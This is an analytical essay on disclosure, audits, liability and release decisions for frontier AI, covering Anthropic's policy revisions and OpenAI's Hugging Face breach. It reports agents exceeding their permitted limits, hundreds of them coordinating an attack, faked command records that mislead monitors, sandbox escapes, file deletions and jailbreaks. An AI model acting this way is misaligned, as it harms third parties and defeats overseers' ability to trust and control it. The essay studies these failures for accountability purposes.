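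attacks with disclosure ÷ attacks without = increase in attack rate ÷ increase in repair speed.

If publication makes attacks 1.5 times as frequent, for example, the ratio is 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6, or 40% fewer attacks in total. On these assumptions, publication increases the total only if it makes attacks more than 2.5 times as frequent.

Even after a company releases a patch, users remain at risk until they install it. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that attacks jumped when a company patched a flaw that had been secret until then, and declined only gradually. This makes sense because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what the company fixed, then target people who haven't updated. Both studies are old, and many programs now update themselves.

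Many weaknesses in AI models are of little use to attackers. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted its own users' files by accident, and warning people about this gave criminals very little. The worry is mainly about jailbreaks, prompt injection and dangerous knowledge, where the argument from software is weaker because repairs can take longer. A programmer can usually find the lines of code that cause a bug, but a model's vulnerability to a jailbreak depends on billions of numbers set in training. The developer can retrain the model, which takes time and may cause other problems, or add a filter, which may stop the published jailbreak but miss a variation on it. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding new universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had blocked the earlier ones. If a developer has released a model's weights, it can't repair copies that others have downloaded.

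Suppose publication again makes attacks 1.5 times as frequent, but the developer fixes the model only 1.2 times as fast. The number of attacks before the fix is then 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25 times as high, an increase of 25%. These figures are invented, and I know of no study that measures either for AI models.

Developers that run a model on their own servers do have a big advantage over software companies, because a new filter protects all their customers at once without anyone having to install anything. They can also watch for people trying the published trick and close their accounts. If a filter is good enough, they may deal with a weakness faster than a software company could.

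Whether disclosure increases risk depends heavily on how much detail it includes. Attackers already assume that every model has jailbreaks, so they learn little from reading this in a system card. The exact wording of a working jailbreak is much more useful to them.

### Who gets the detail?

Developers can therefore publish the finding and give the dangerous details to fewer people. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate AI risks. Participants wanted to share general insights widely but reserve detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some suggested several levels of access, depending on a recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. They also thought that the structure of a risk estimate, such as the steps an attack would require, was often more useful to others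 than the exact numbers, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

For a jailbreak, the public might learn that testers had got past the safeguards, how long it took them and whether the developer had blocked the method. Other developers and government testers would get the method so they could try it on other models. Only the developer and its auditors would see the harmful answers.

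Auditors don't necessarily need to take secrets away with them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already make similar arrangements with potential buyers and with penetration testers, whom they pay to break into their systems.

Developers can also wait to disclose a weakness until they have fixed it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving safety hazards in AI systems public identifiers, to complement the CVE numbers that the software industry uses for security flaws. A deployer could then look up which hazards the developer had fixed. This would work well for a weakness such as a missing check on deletions, but less well for jailbreaks, which developers rarely eliminate permanently.

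Under tiered disclosure, companies could use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. Anthropic's policy, for instance, allows it to redact risk reports for public safety, but also to protect trade secrets or comply with contracts. In a later version, Anthropic promises to acknowledge each redaction and try to give a brief reason for it. When outside reviewers examine a report, they also comment on whether the redactions are justified and whether the hidden material matters to any disagreement they have with the company. Readers still have to trust the reviewers, but they would have much less reason to trust a company that decided alone what to withhold.

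### Warnings as a licence

People who disclose a conflict of interest may behave worse afterwards. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, so they got advice from other students who could examine it closely. Guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Other advisers earned more when the guess was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The guessers knew about this conflict of interest in one version of the experiment but not in another.

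| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the guessers more suspicious. Their guesses averaged $3.35 below the advice without disclosure and $6.02 below it with disclosure, a difference of $2.67. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4.00, so the average guess still went up by $1.33. As a result, the advisers earned more and the guessers earned less.

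Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say. They may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the other person has had fair warning. In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found support for both explanations. They also found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it next to unbiased advice.

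AI developers may behave like this, but that is only an inference. A manager who has disclosed a weakness in the system card might feel that customers now use the model at their own risk, and so approve a release she would otherwise have delayed. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol with a warning but without the earlier cautionary instructions, which seems consistent with the experiments. However, OpenAI said it did this to make the model more independent, and there is no evidence that the warning influenced the decision.

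The experiment differs from AI disclosure in important ways. The advisers disclosed a motive to mislead, whereas a system card discloses a fault in a product. The student advisers also had no reputation to protect, while an AI company has to sell its next model to people who remember the last one. And specialists who read system cards for a living are probably harder to fool than the students who received the advice.

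The best reason for optimism comes from a later study, Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. When they would have to disclose the conflict, or could choose to, they tended to avoid it so that they could disclose having none. So disclosure may make people more careful when they can remove the problem, but less careful when they can't. If the same is true of AI companies, disclosure is more likely to help with carelessness about files than with jailbreaks.

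One could test this by checking whether developers fix the weaknesses they disclose more slowly than similar ones they keep to themselves. Outsiders can't make this comparison at the moment because they don't know about the undisclosed weaknesses, but an auditor with access to a company's internal list of known weaknesses could.

### Penalties for candour

Companies that publish their failures give journalists something to write about and may give lawyers evidence. QbitAI criticised OpenAI for having known about the deletion problem, and could do so only because OpenAI had published it. A company that had never tested for the problem would have escaped that criticism.

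Even careful experts can unintentionally reward developers for not disclosing mistakes. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for exposing its models' reasoning to grading and applauded OpenAI, which had made the same kind of mistake but hadn't yet disclosed it. Redwood couldn't have known about OpenAI's mistake, and its criticism of Anthropic was still useful.

No one seems to have measured how much candour hurts an AI company through lost sales, bad press or lawsuits. Candour also has benefits, since the companies that disclose most about safety tend to get the best grades from outside experts. But a company may leave things out if it merely suspects that disclosing them would hurt it.

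One remedy is for critics to be at least as hard on companies that stay silent as on those that disclose problems. Otherwise, their criticism will fall mostly on the companies that disclose the most. A reviewer who objects to a training error in one company's card can name the rivals that haven't said whether they made the same error, and point out that their models may be more dangerous. She can also give a company more credit for a poor card than for no card.

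If enough people reason this way, staying silent hurts developers, and they disclose one after another, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose three developers know that their agents delete the wrong files in 1%, 3% and 5% of difficult tests. If customers assume that a silent developer is average, they will expect a rate of 3%, so the developer with the 1% rate gains by publishing. The average for the other two is now 4%, so the developer with the 3% rate publishes as well. Customers can then work out that the remaining developer has the highest rate.

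Customers' suspicion of missing results can easily fail to make AI developers disclose them, since few customers know which figures to expect. A developer can also skip a test so that it has no result to hide. Requiring tests would help more than relying on suspicion alone.

Another remedy is legal protection for people who report a danger early. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe asked what would protect a developer, an outside tester or a government body that disclosed a risk before anyone had a way to reduce it. They suggested safe harbours, which shield people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. They also wanted a neutral body outside government and industry to collect such reports. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours for safety researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices, but want to avoid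 a gap in liability.

That gap is the main objection. If reporting a weakness gave a developer immunity for the resulting harm, the developer could report it, leave it unfixed and let its customers bear the losses. A better law would protect the report without excusing the conduct. Under such a law, if OpenAI had told regulators in May 2026 that its agents were passing messages to each other, a court might refuse to accept the report as evidence against the company. Hugging Face could still sue over the July break-in, using its own records and OpenAI's logs. Victims would lose some useful evidence, so the law is worth having only if it leads companies to make reports they otherwise wouldn't.

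Employees need protection as well, because a company's reports depend on what staff are willing to tell their managers. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and promises not to impose agreements that would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

The same worry about punishing honesty came up when Anthropic changed that policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought it was bad for people to become afraid to admit mistakes or to change policies that weren't working. He wanted critics to judge the new policy on its merits, but many of them objected to the change itself.

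### From a promise to a report

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy required particular safeguards if a model reached a set threshold, such as being able to significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. Version 3.0, from February 2026, relies much more on Anthropic publishing its plans and reasoning.

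| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If the necessary safeguards aren't ready | Use equally good temporary measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Explain in a risk report why the benefits justify the risk |
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | When a model in training is as capable as one that needs stronger security, and that security isn't ready | When it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
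| Safeguards for future models | Anthropic must specify them before training or deploying a model that needs them | Public goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which Anthropic can change |
| What the public gets | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports when a model comes out | A redacted risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead lasts only while it believes its lead is significant. It has not promised to delay if the race is close and a competitor has weak safeguards. It calls its roadmap goals "not hard commitments" and says it will openly grade its own progress towards them.

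The old promise also had an exception. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 made this reasoning for lowering safeguards central to the policy.

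### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said it made the change partly because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

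Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Some safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future requirements so they were easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

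Anthropic argued mainly that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company may not prevent a catastrophe that another company's model could cause. But every developer can say the same about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The argument also assumes that a pause by Anthropic would not persuade anyone else to slow down or a government to step in.

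Anthropic still lists protections that it intends to keep whatever its competitors do, including its existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. GovAI stressed that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protection. Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report, instead of just receiving it, if Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar dangers.

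### The critics' case

Critics objected mostly to the loss of the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if it would be dangerous, and treated this as a question of trust. In a reply to Karnofsky under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter recalled Anthropic employees who had called the policy an explicit commitment and said that people should hold the company to it. In a remark reproduced on the LessWrong page for thezvi's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

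Karnofsky conceded that he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy at the start if he had expected changes to be judged this way. This is a fair point about policy design, since a modest promise that a company keeps may be better than an ambitious one it drops. But people who relied on the ambitious promise, perhaps when deciding to work for Anthropic or support it in public, can't undo that decision.

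Anthropic says that its old policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, because it needed them to comply with its own standard. It hopes that public goals will push its staff in the same way. Critics can argue that the filters are evidence that a requirement works, and the public goals are not requirements in the same sense. If Anthropic misses a roadmap goal, it has to report the failure, but it doesn't have to hold back a model.

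The early results don't settle this. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both may prove valuable, but starting a project and writing a report are much easier than delaying a profitable model.

Competition, politics and unreliable tests gave Anthropic reasons to drop its promise even without risk reports, so we can't conclude that disclosure caused the change. But the reports made the change easier to defend, and GovAI describes them as compensation for it. They may be decent compensation if they lead governments to act, which is one of Anthropic's hopes, but they are poor compensation if the company acknowledges a serious danger and nobody has the power or the will to stop it.

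### Later revisions

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Trust approve the choice of outside reviewers. By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic said that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the policy didn't cover. This commitment is slightly stronger than before, but Anthropic could keep it without ever pausing.

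Anthropic has also changed its promises about disclosure. In version 3.0, it said it would share unredacted risk reports with its regular-clearance staff. By version 3.4, it promised the full text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest of the regular-clearance staff. That is still more than under version 2.2, when most of them received only summaries. But the board can change these promises after consulting the Trust, as it did with the promise to pause.

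## How does disclosure compare with audits, liability and the power to stop a release?

Anthropic's board can revise what the company promises to publish, and OpenAI decides which of its failures to report. Audits, lawsuits and government orders give people outside the company some influence. The comparison with disclosure depends on who learns of a weakness, who verifies it, who can require a change, when this happens and what it costs. Anyone can read a published system card, and producing one costs the developer fairly little because the developer has already run most of the tests. But often no outsider has verified the card, and readers can't order the developer to change anything.

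### Four levels of audit

An AI audit can range from a few weeks of testing one model to years of access to everything a company does. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four "AI Assurance Levels", so that readers know how far they can rely on an auditor's conclusion. The proposal's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
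|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in areas it didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
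| 3: high | Several years | All models and training data; any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would largely take the company's word for how it trained the model and what else it was running. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, confirms that customers get the same model, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies, though in January 2026 they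 considered only level 1 achievable straight away. Level 4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the US and China, where each side would suspect the other of cheating.

A short audit can assess one model correctly but miss the danger from another at the same company, which Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. In early July 2026, an auditor could have found the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol well controlled while a research model elsewhere in the company was about to do most of the damage at Hugging Face. A level 2 auditor would also have had to choose to look at the research model, but would have had a better chance of noticing the problem because it could have talked to both the staff who had seen agents passing messages in May and the security staff who didn't know about it.

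Audits also go out of date. A company can change a model's instructions, filters or tools in an afternoon, and an audit of the old setup would then be weak evidence about the new one. OpenAI, for example, dropped the extra cautionary instructions it had given earlier models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when an assumption stops being true.

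An audit costs little compared with the possible losses from an accident. A $1 million audit pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by one percentage point. Finding qualified auditors is probably harder than finding the money.

None of the four levels lets the auditor order a change. However, the company usually sees the findings before publication and can fix a problem first. This creates the same incentive as a system card, except that the company can't reword the passage instead of fixing the problem, because someone else writes it.

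### What access added after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach at its offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own. It was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

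Access let the investigators check whether OpenAI had given them a complete record, which a reader of a system card cannot do. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They asked for more, and OpenAI added 1,196, including every transcript that matched a simple search for the agents' message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

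They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents that had nearly used up their budgets to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would help the rest. Together, the agents achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have. Most tests in system cards run one agent at a time, so they would not reveal this.

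The investigators also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes they spotted were small trials, but the finding is important for any company that relies on such records to monitor its models.

Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it had given the agents. The outside investigators filled part of this gap by reporting that each agent was clearly instructed to use only one particular vulnerability and told that it would fail if it used any other approach. This counts against the innocent explanation that nobody had told the agents what was off limits.

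It is hard to say exactly how much the public would have missed without the investigators, since OpenAI drew partly on their work for its own report. OpenAI also restricted the investigation to dates it set and seven questions it agreed to. The questions did not cover what anyone trying to prevent another breach would most want to know: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's repairs would work.

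The investigators could not run the main model involved. The Decoder reports that METR considers this necessary for a thorough investigation, along with the ability to search training data for similar incidents. The investigators initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had gaps. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

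OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they pointed out. They took no payment from OpenAI.

This investigation came too late to protect Hugging Face, but outsiders can also look for faults before an accident. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks trying to get past a company's internal monitoring. The first was at Anthropic in March 2026, and the second, with a colleague from Redwood, was at OpenAI in October. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times. If the companies fixed them, these exercises may have made people safer than a long report on a past failure could.

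### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them about as much access as an employee has. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same.

Anthropic announced in October that METR had begun work as an independent evaluator. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined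 redactions, which METR can publicly question.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they do other significant business with. If Accenture's evaluators offended Anthropic, the firm could lose much more than the evaluation fee.

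OpenAI was slower and offered less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. For example, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

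According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This prevents Apollo from reporting rumours as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep out something true that only one employee could know. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

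Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who helped uncover the wiki incident, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

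These limits matter because the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach never reached the staff who needed them. An assessor who can read everyday messages might notice such a gap, but one who has to ask for particular people and documents must already suspect the problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also reports that METR's work at OpenAI will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) thezvi thought OpenAI had chosen good assessors and deserved some credit for doing this voluntarily, but had not kept Altman's promise.

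Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside assessors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it said were violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, staff who have heard both accounts will probably be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

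Companies have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator with access to several developers' secrets would be an attractive target for spies. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

By late November, the new arrangements had produced few results. METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The first came only five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so METR presumably did most of that work under older arrangements. OpenAI's assessors had barely started. Earlier reviews are a better guide to what such reviews can achieve. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk from automated AI research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A revision would make the report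 more accurate, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic had changed a model or a safeguard.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

A developer that can choose its auditor can avoid one known to be harsh. Auditors know this, so even an honest one has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. At level 3, they want someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. They also propose a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

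Donations can solve part of the problem. METR says it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need OpenAI's money. But it still needs OpenAI's permission to enter the building, and it may worry that the company won't invite it back after a hostile report.

From 2028, Illinois will require the AI developers covered by its law to arrange audits. But a compulsory audit can still be shallow if the law lets the developer choose the auditor and decide what the auditor sees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice, for example, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. They found that evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

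### When a warning is not enough

Audits mostly depend on the developer's cooperation, but in a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its staff testify under oath. If the company loses, it has to pay for the harm.

American product law differs between states, but people who sue over a dangerous product usually claim failure to warn, defective design or both. Failure to warn means that reasonable warnings or instructions could have reduced a foreseeable risk. Under the American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced that risk. For either claim, the lack of the warning, instructions or alternative design must also have made the product not reasonably safe. California, where many AI developers are based, also lets people prove a design defect by showing that the product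 was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

A good warning generally doesn't excuse a bad design if a reasonable safer one was available. The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, although a label on the tyre warned against it, and the tyre exploded. The court upheld the finding that the tyre was defective, because a safer design existed and a jury could decide that the manufacturer should have used it even though it had warned users. The safety standard for machinery likewise ranks warnings below safer designs.

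The file-deleting agent from earlier caused an expected loss of $5 per job. A warning that prevented 2.4% of the harm would save 12 cents per job, while a confirmation prompt that stopped nine out of ten wrong deletions would save $4.50. If the prompt takes only a few cents' worth of the user's time, a developer would struggle to argue that the warning was a reasonable substitute.

The people who lost files to GPT-5.6 Sol would face other obstacles if they sued. OpenAI could argue that these users had switched off the protections themselves, which may reduce what it owes or defeat the claim. Product liability law mainly covers injuries and property damage, and courts may not treat deleted data as property. The users may also have accepted terms that limit OpenAI's liability.

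### A published weakness in court

A developer can use its own disclosure as a defence by arguing that the customer knew about the danger and went ahead anyway. But this works only if the warning was adequate. A sentence deep in a system card may not be adequate if the developer had good reason to think ordinary users would never see it.

The person suing can use the same sentence as evidence that the developer knew about the danger. If OpenAI faced a claim over deleted files, for example, the preview card would show that the company knew about the destructive actions by June 26, before most customers could use the model. That would help prove the harm was foreseeable. In extreme cases, evidence that a company knowingly disregarded a danger can also lead to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

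Liability law gives companies more protection for fixing a product after an accident than for disclosing its weaknesses beforehand. In federal courts, people generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident as proof that the product was defective, because lawmakers didn't want companies to delay repairs for fear of lawsuits. (California's courts don't apply this rule to strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.) The federal rule doesn't cover weaknesses that the company published before the accident, so lawyers may advise a developer to say less in its system card, even if they also advise it to fix the fault.

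### The ChatGPT lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT was a defective product that gave their son instructions, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents about known dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blames misuse of the product and cites its terms, which forbid users from seeking advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of information. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act.

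In its defence, OpenAI treats its published terms as a warning, but the family's claim is mostly about design. If a court decides that OpenAI could reasonably have built a chatbot that recognised a teenager in danger and stopped, the terms may not help the company much. If it decides that the death had other causes, or that OpenAI could not have foreseen how the teenager would use the product, the design claim may fail.

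In February 2026, a California court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes several basic questions that were still open in May. One is whether a chatbot counts as a product, since product liability doesn't apply to services and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". In a case against Character Technologies, a court treated a chatbot as a product because the complaint concerned specific design features. Courts also have to decide whether free speech protections apply to what a chatbot writes, and whether it falls under a law that shields internet platforms from liability for other people's content.

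In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three more cases against OpenAI. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that one concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and that the plaintiffs in the other two say months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. OpenAI can contest both the alleged facts and the cause of the harm.

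Lawsuits can change products long before a verdict. Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 as a result of the Raine case. A month later, OpenAI relaxed some other restrictions related to mental health, so the threat of damages did not make it more cautious in every respect. Still, the lawsuit led to a change within months of being filed, and no published warning to ChatGPT's users has as clearly led to one.

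### Making developers pay for harm to strangers

Liability can also help people who never chose the product. In the earlier example, disclosure gave the user no reason to stop running an agent that was worth $95 a day to her and cost strangers an expected $200. If she had to compensate them, she would expect to lose $105 a day and would stop. If the developer had to pay instead, it would have a reason to fix the agent or charge her more.

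Liability works only if victims can find out who harmed them, which may require the developer's incident report. So lawsuits depend partly on disclosure, even though they also discourage it.

Lawsuits are also slow, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. If an accident would cost $10 trillion and the developer could pay at most $1 trillion, the threat of damages makes the developer care about only a tenth of the harm. Insurance might help with smaller accidents, because an insurer can demand safeguards in advance.

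Governments can also sue. In November, California's attorney general filed a case against OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. Unlike the operator of a small wiki, a state can afford a long case, and it can sue without having suffered a loss itself. If the state wins, the court may be able to order OpenAI to change how it works, which would go further than making it pay damages to individual victims.

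### Two decisions to hold back a model

Anthropic published a long system card for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, but offered the model only to selected partners, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the limits users set. The public learned a great deal about Mythos Preview but fairly little about GPT-6.1.

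The restrictions on access probably mattered more than any difference in disclosure. Most criminals couldn't use either model because neither was generally available. The Mythos Preview card was still somewhat useful, because defenders and governments could learn from it what AI models could now do, and other developers were likely to build similar ones. But if Anthropic had published the same card and opened the model to everyone, attackers could have used the model straight away, and many software companies would have had no time to fix the flaws in their products.

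OpenAI's decision was more drastic but harder to judge from outside. Outsiders don't know what score would have been good enough, or how much commercial considerations influenced OpenAI. They also can't check whether it would apply the same standard to a model it needed more urgently. Publishing the release threshold alongside the results would let them compare one decision with the next.

Both decisions also barely affected internal use. A company that wants to prevent another breach like the one at Hugging Face has to be willing to stop a training run or a test, as well as a launch.

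The companies made these decisions voluntarily. Anthropic has already weakened its promise to pause, and any developer may find it harder to hold back a model when a rival is about to release a better one.

Stopping a release has drawbacks too. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, customers had to wait about seven weeks for its replacement, GPT-6.2. The replacement was also less resistant to jailbreaks, so delaying a release to fix one fault doesn't guarantee a model that is safer in every way. Limiting Mythos Preview to partners kept many small companies from using it to find flaws in their own software.

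A delay can increase risk if the new model is safer than the old one. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped much less often than Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had delayed Mythos 5.2 for two months over a minor fault, customers would have kept using the version that escaped more often.

One can write the choice as a simple comparison. Delay is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of an accident × cost of the accident > cost of the delay.

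Suppose a delay costs $500 million and an accident would cost $100 billion. To be worth it, the delay has to lower the chance of the accident by more than half a percentage point. Nobody can measure the risk of a rare accident that precisely, so anyone with the power to stop releases will sometimes block a safe model or allow a dangerous one.

### The European Commission's power

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these aren't enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. For both kinds of evaluation, it can ask for access to the model and its source code.

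The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the law, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concerns. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may first discuss the problem with the developer, and can make any promises the developer makes legally binding. A developer that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

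This is much stronger than asking a company to publish a system card, but developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so an order will usually come after people have started using it. Recalling a model is practically impossible once people have downloaded its weights. The power applies to models on the EU market, so it is poorly suited to a research model that a company in San Francisco is testing internally.

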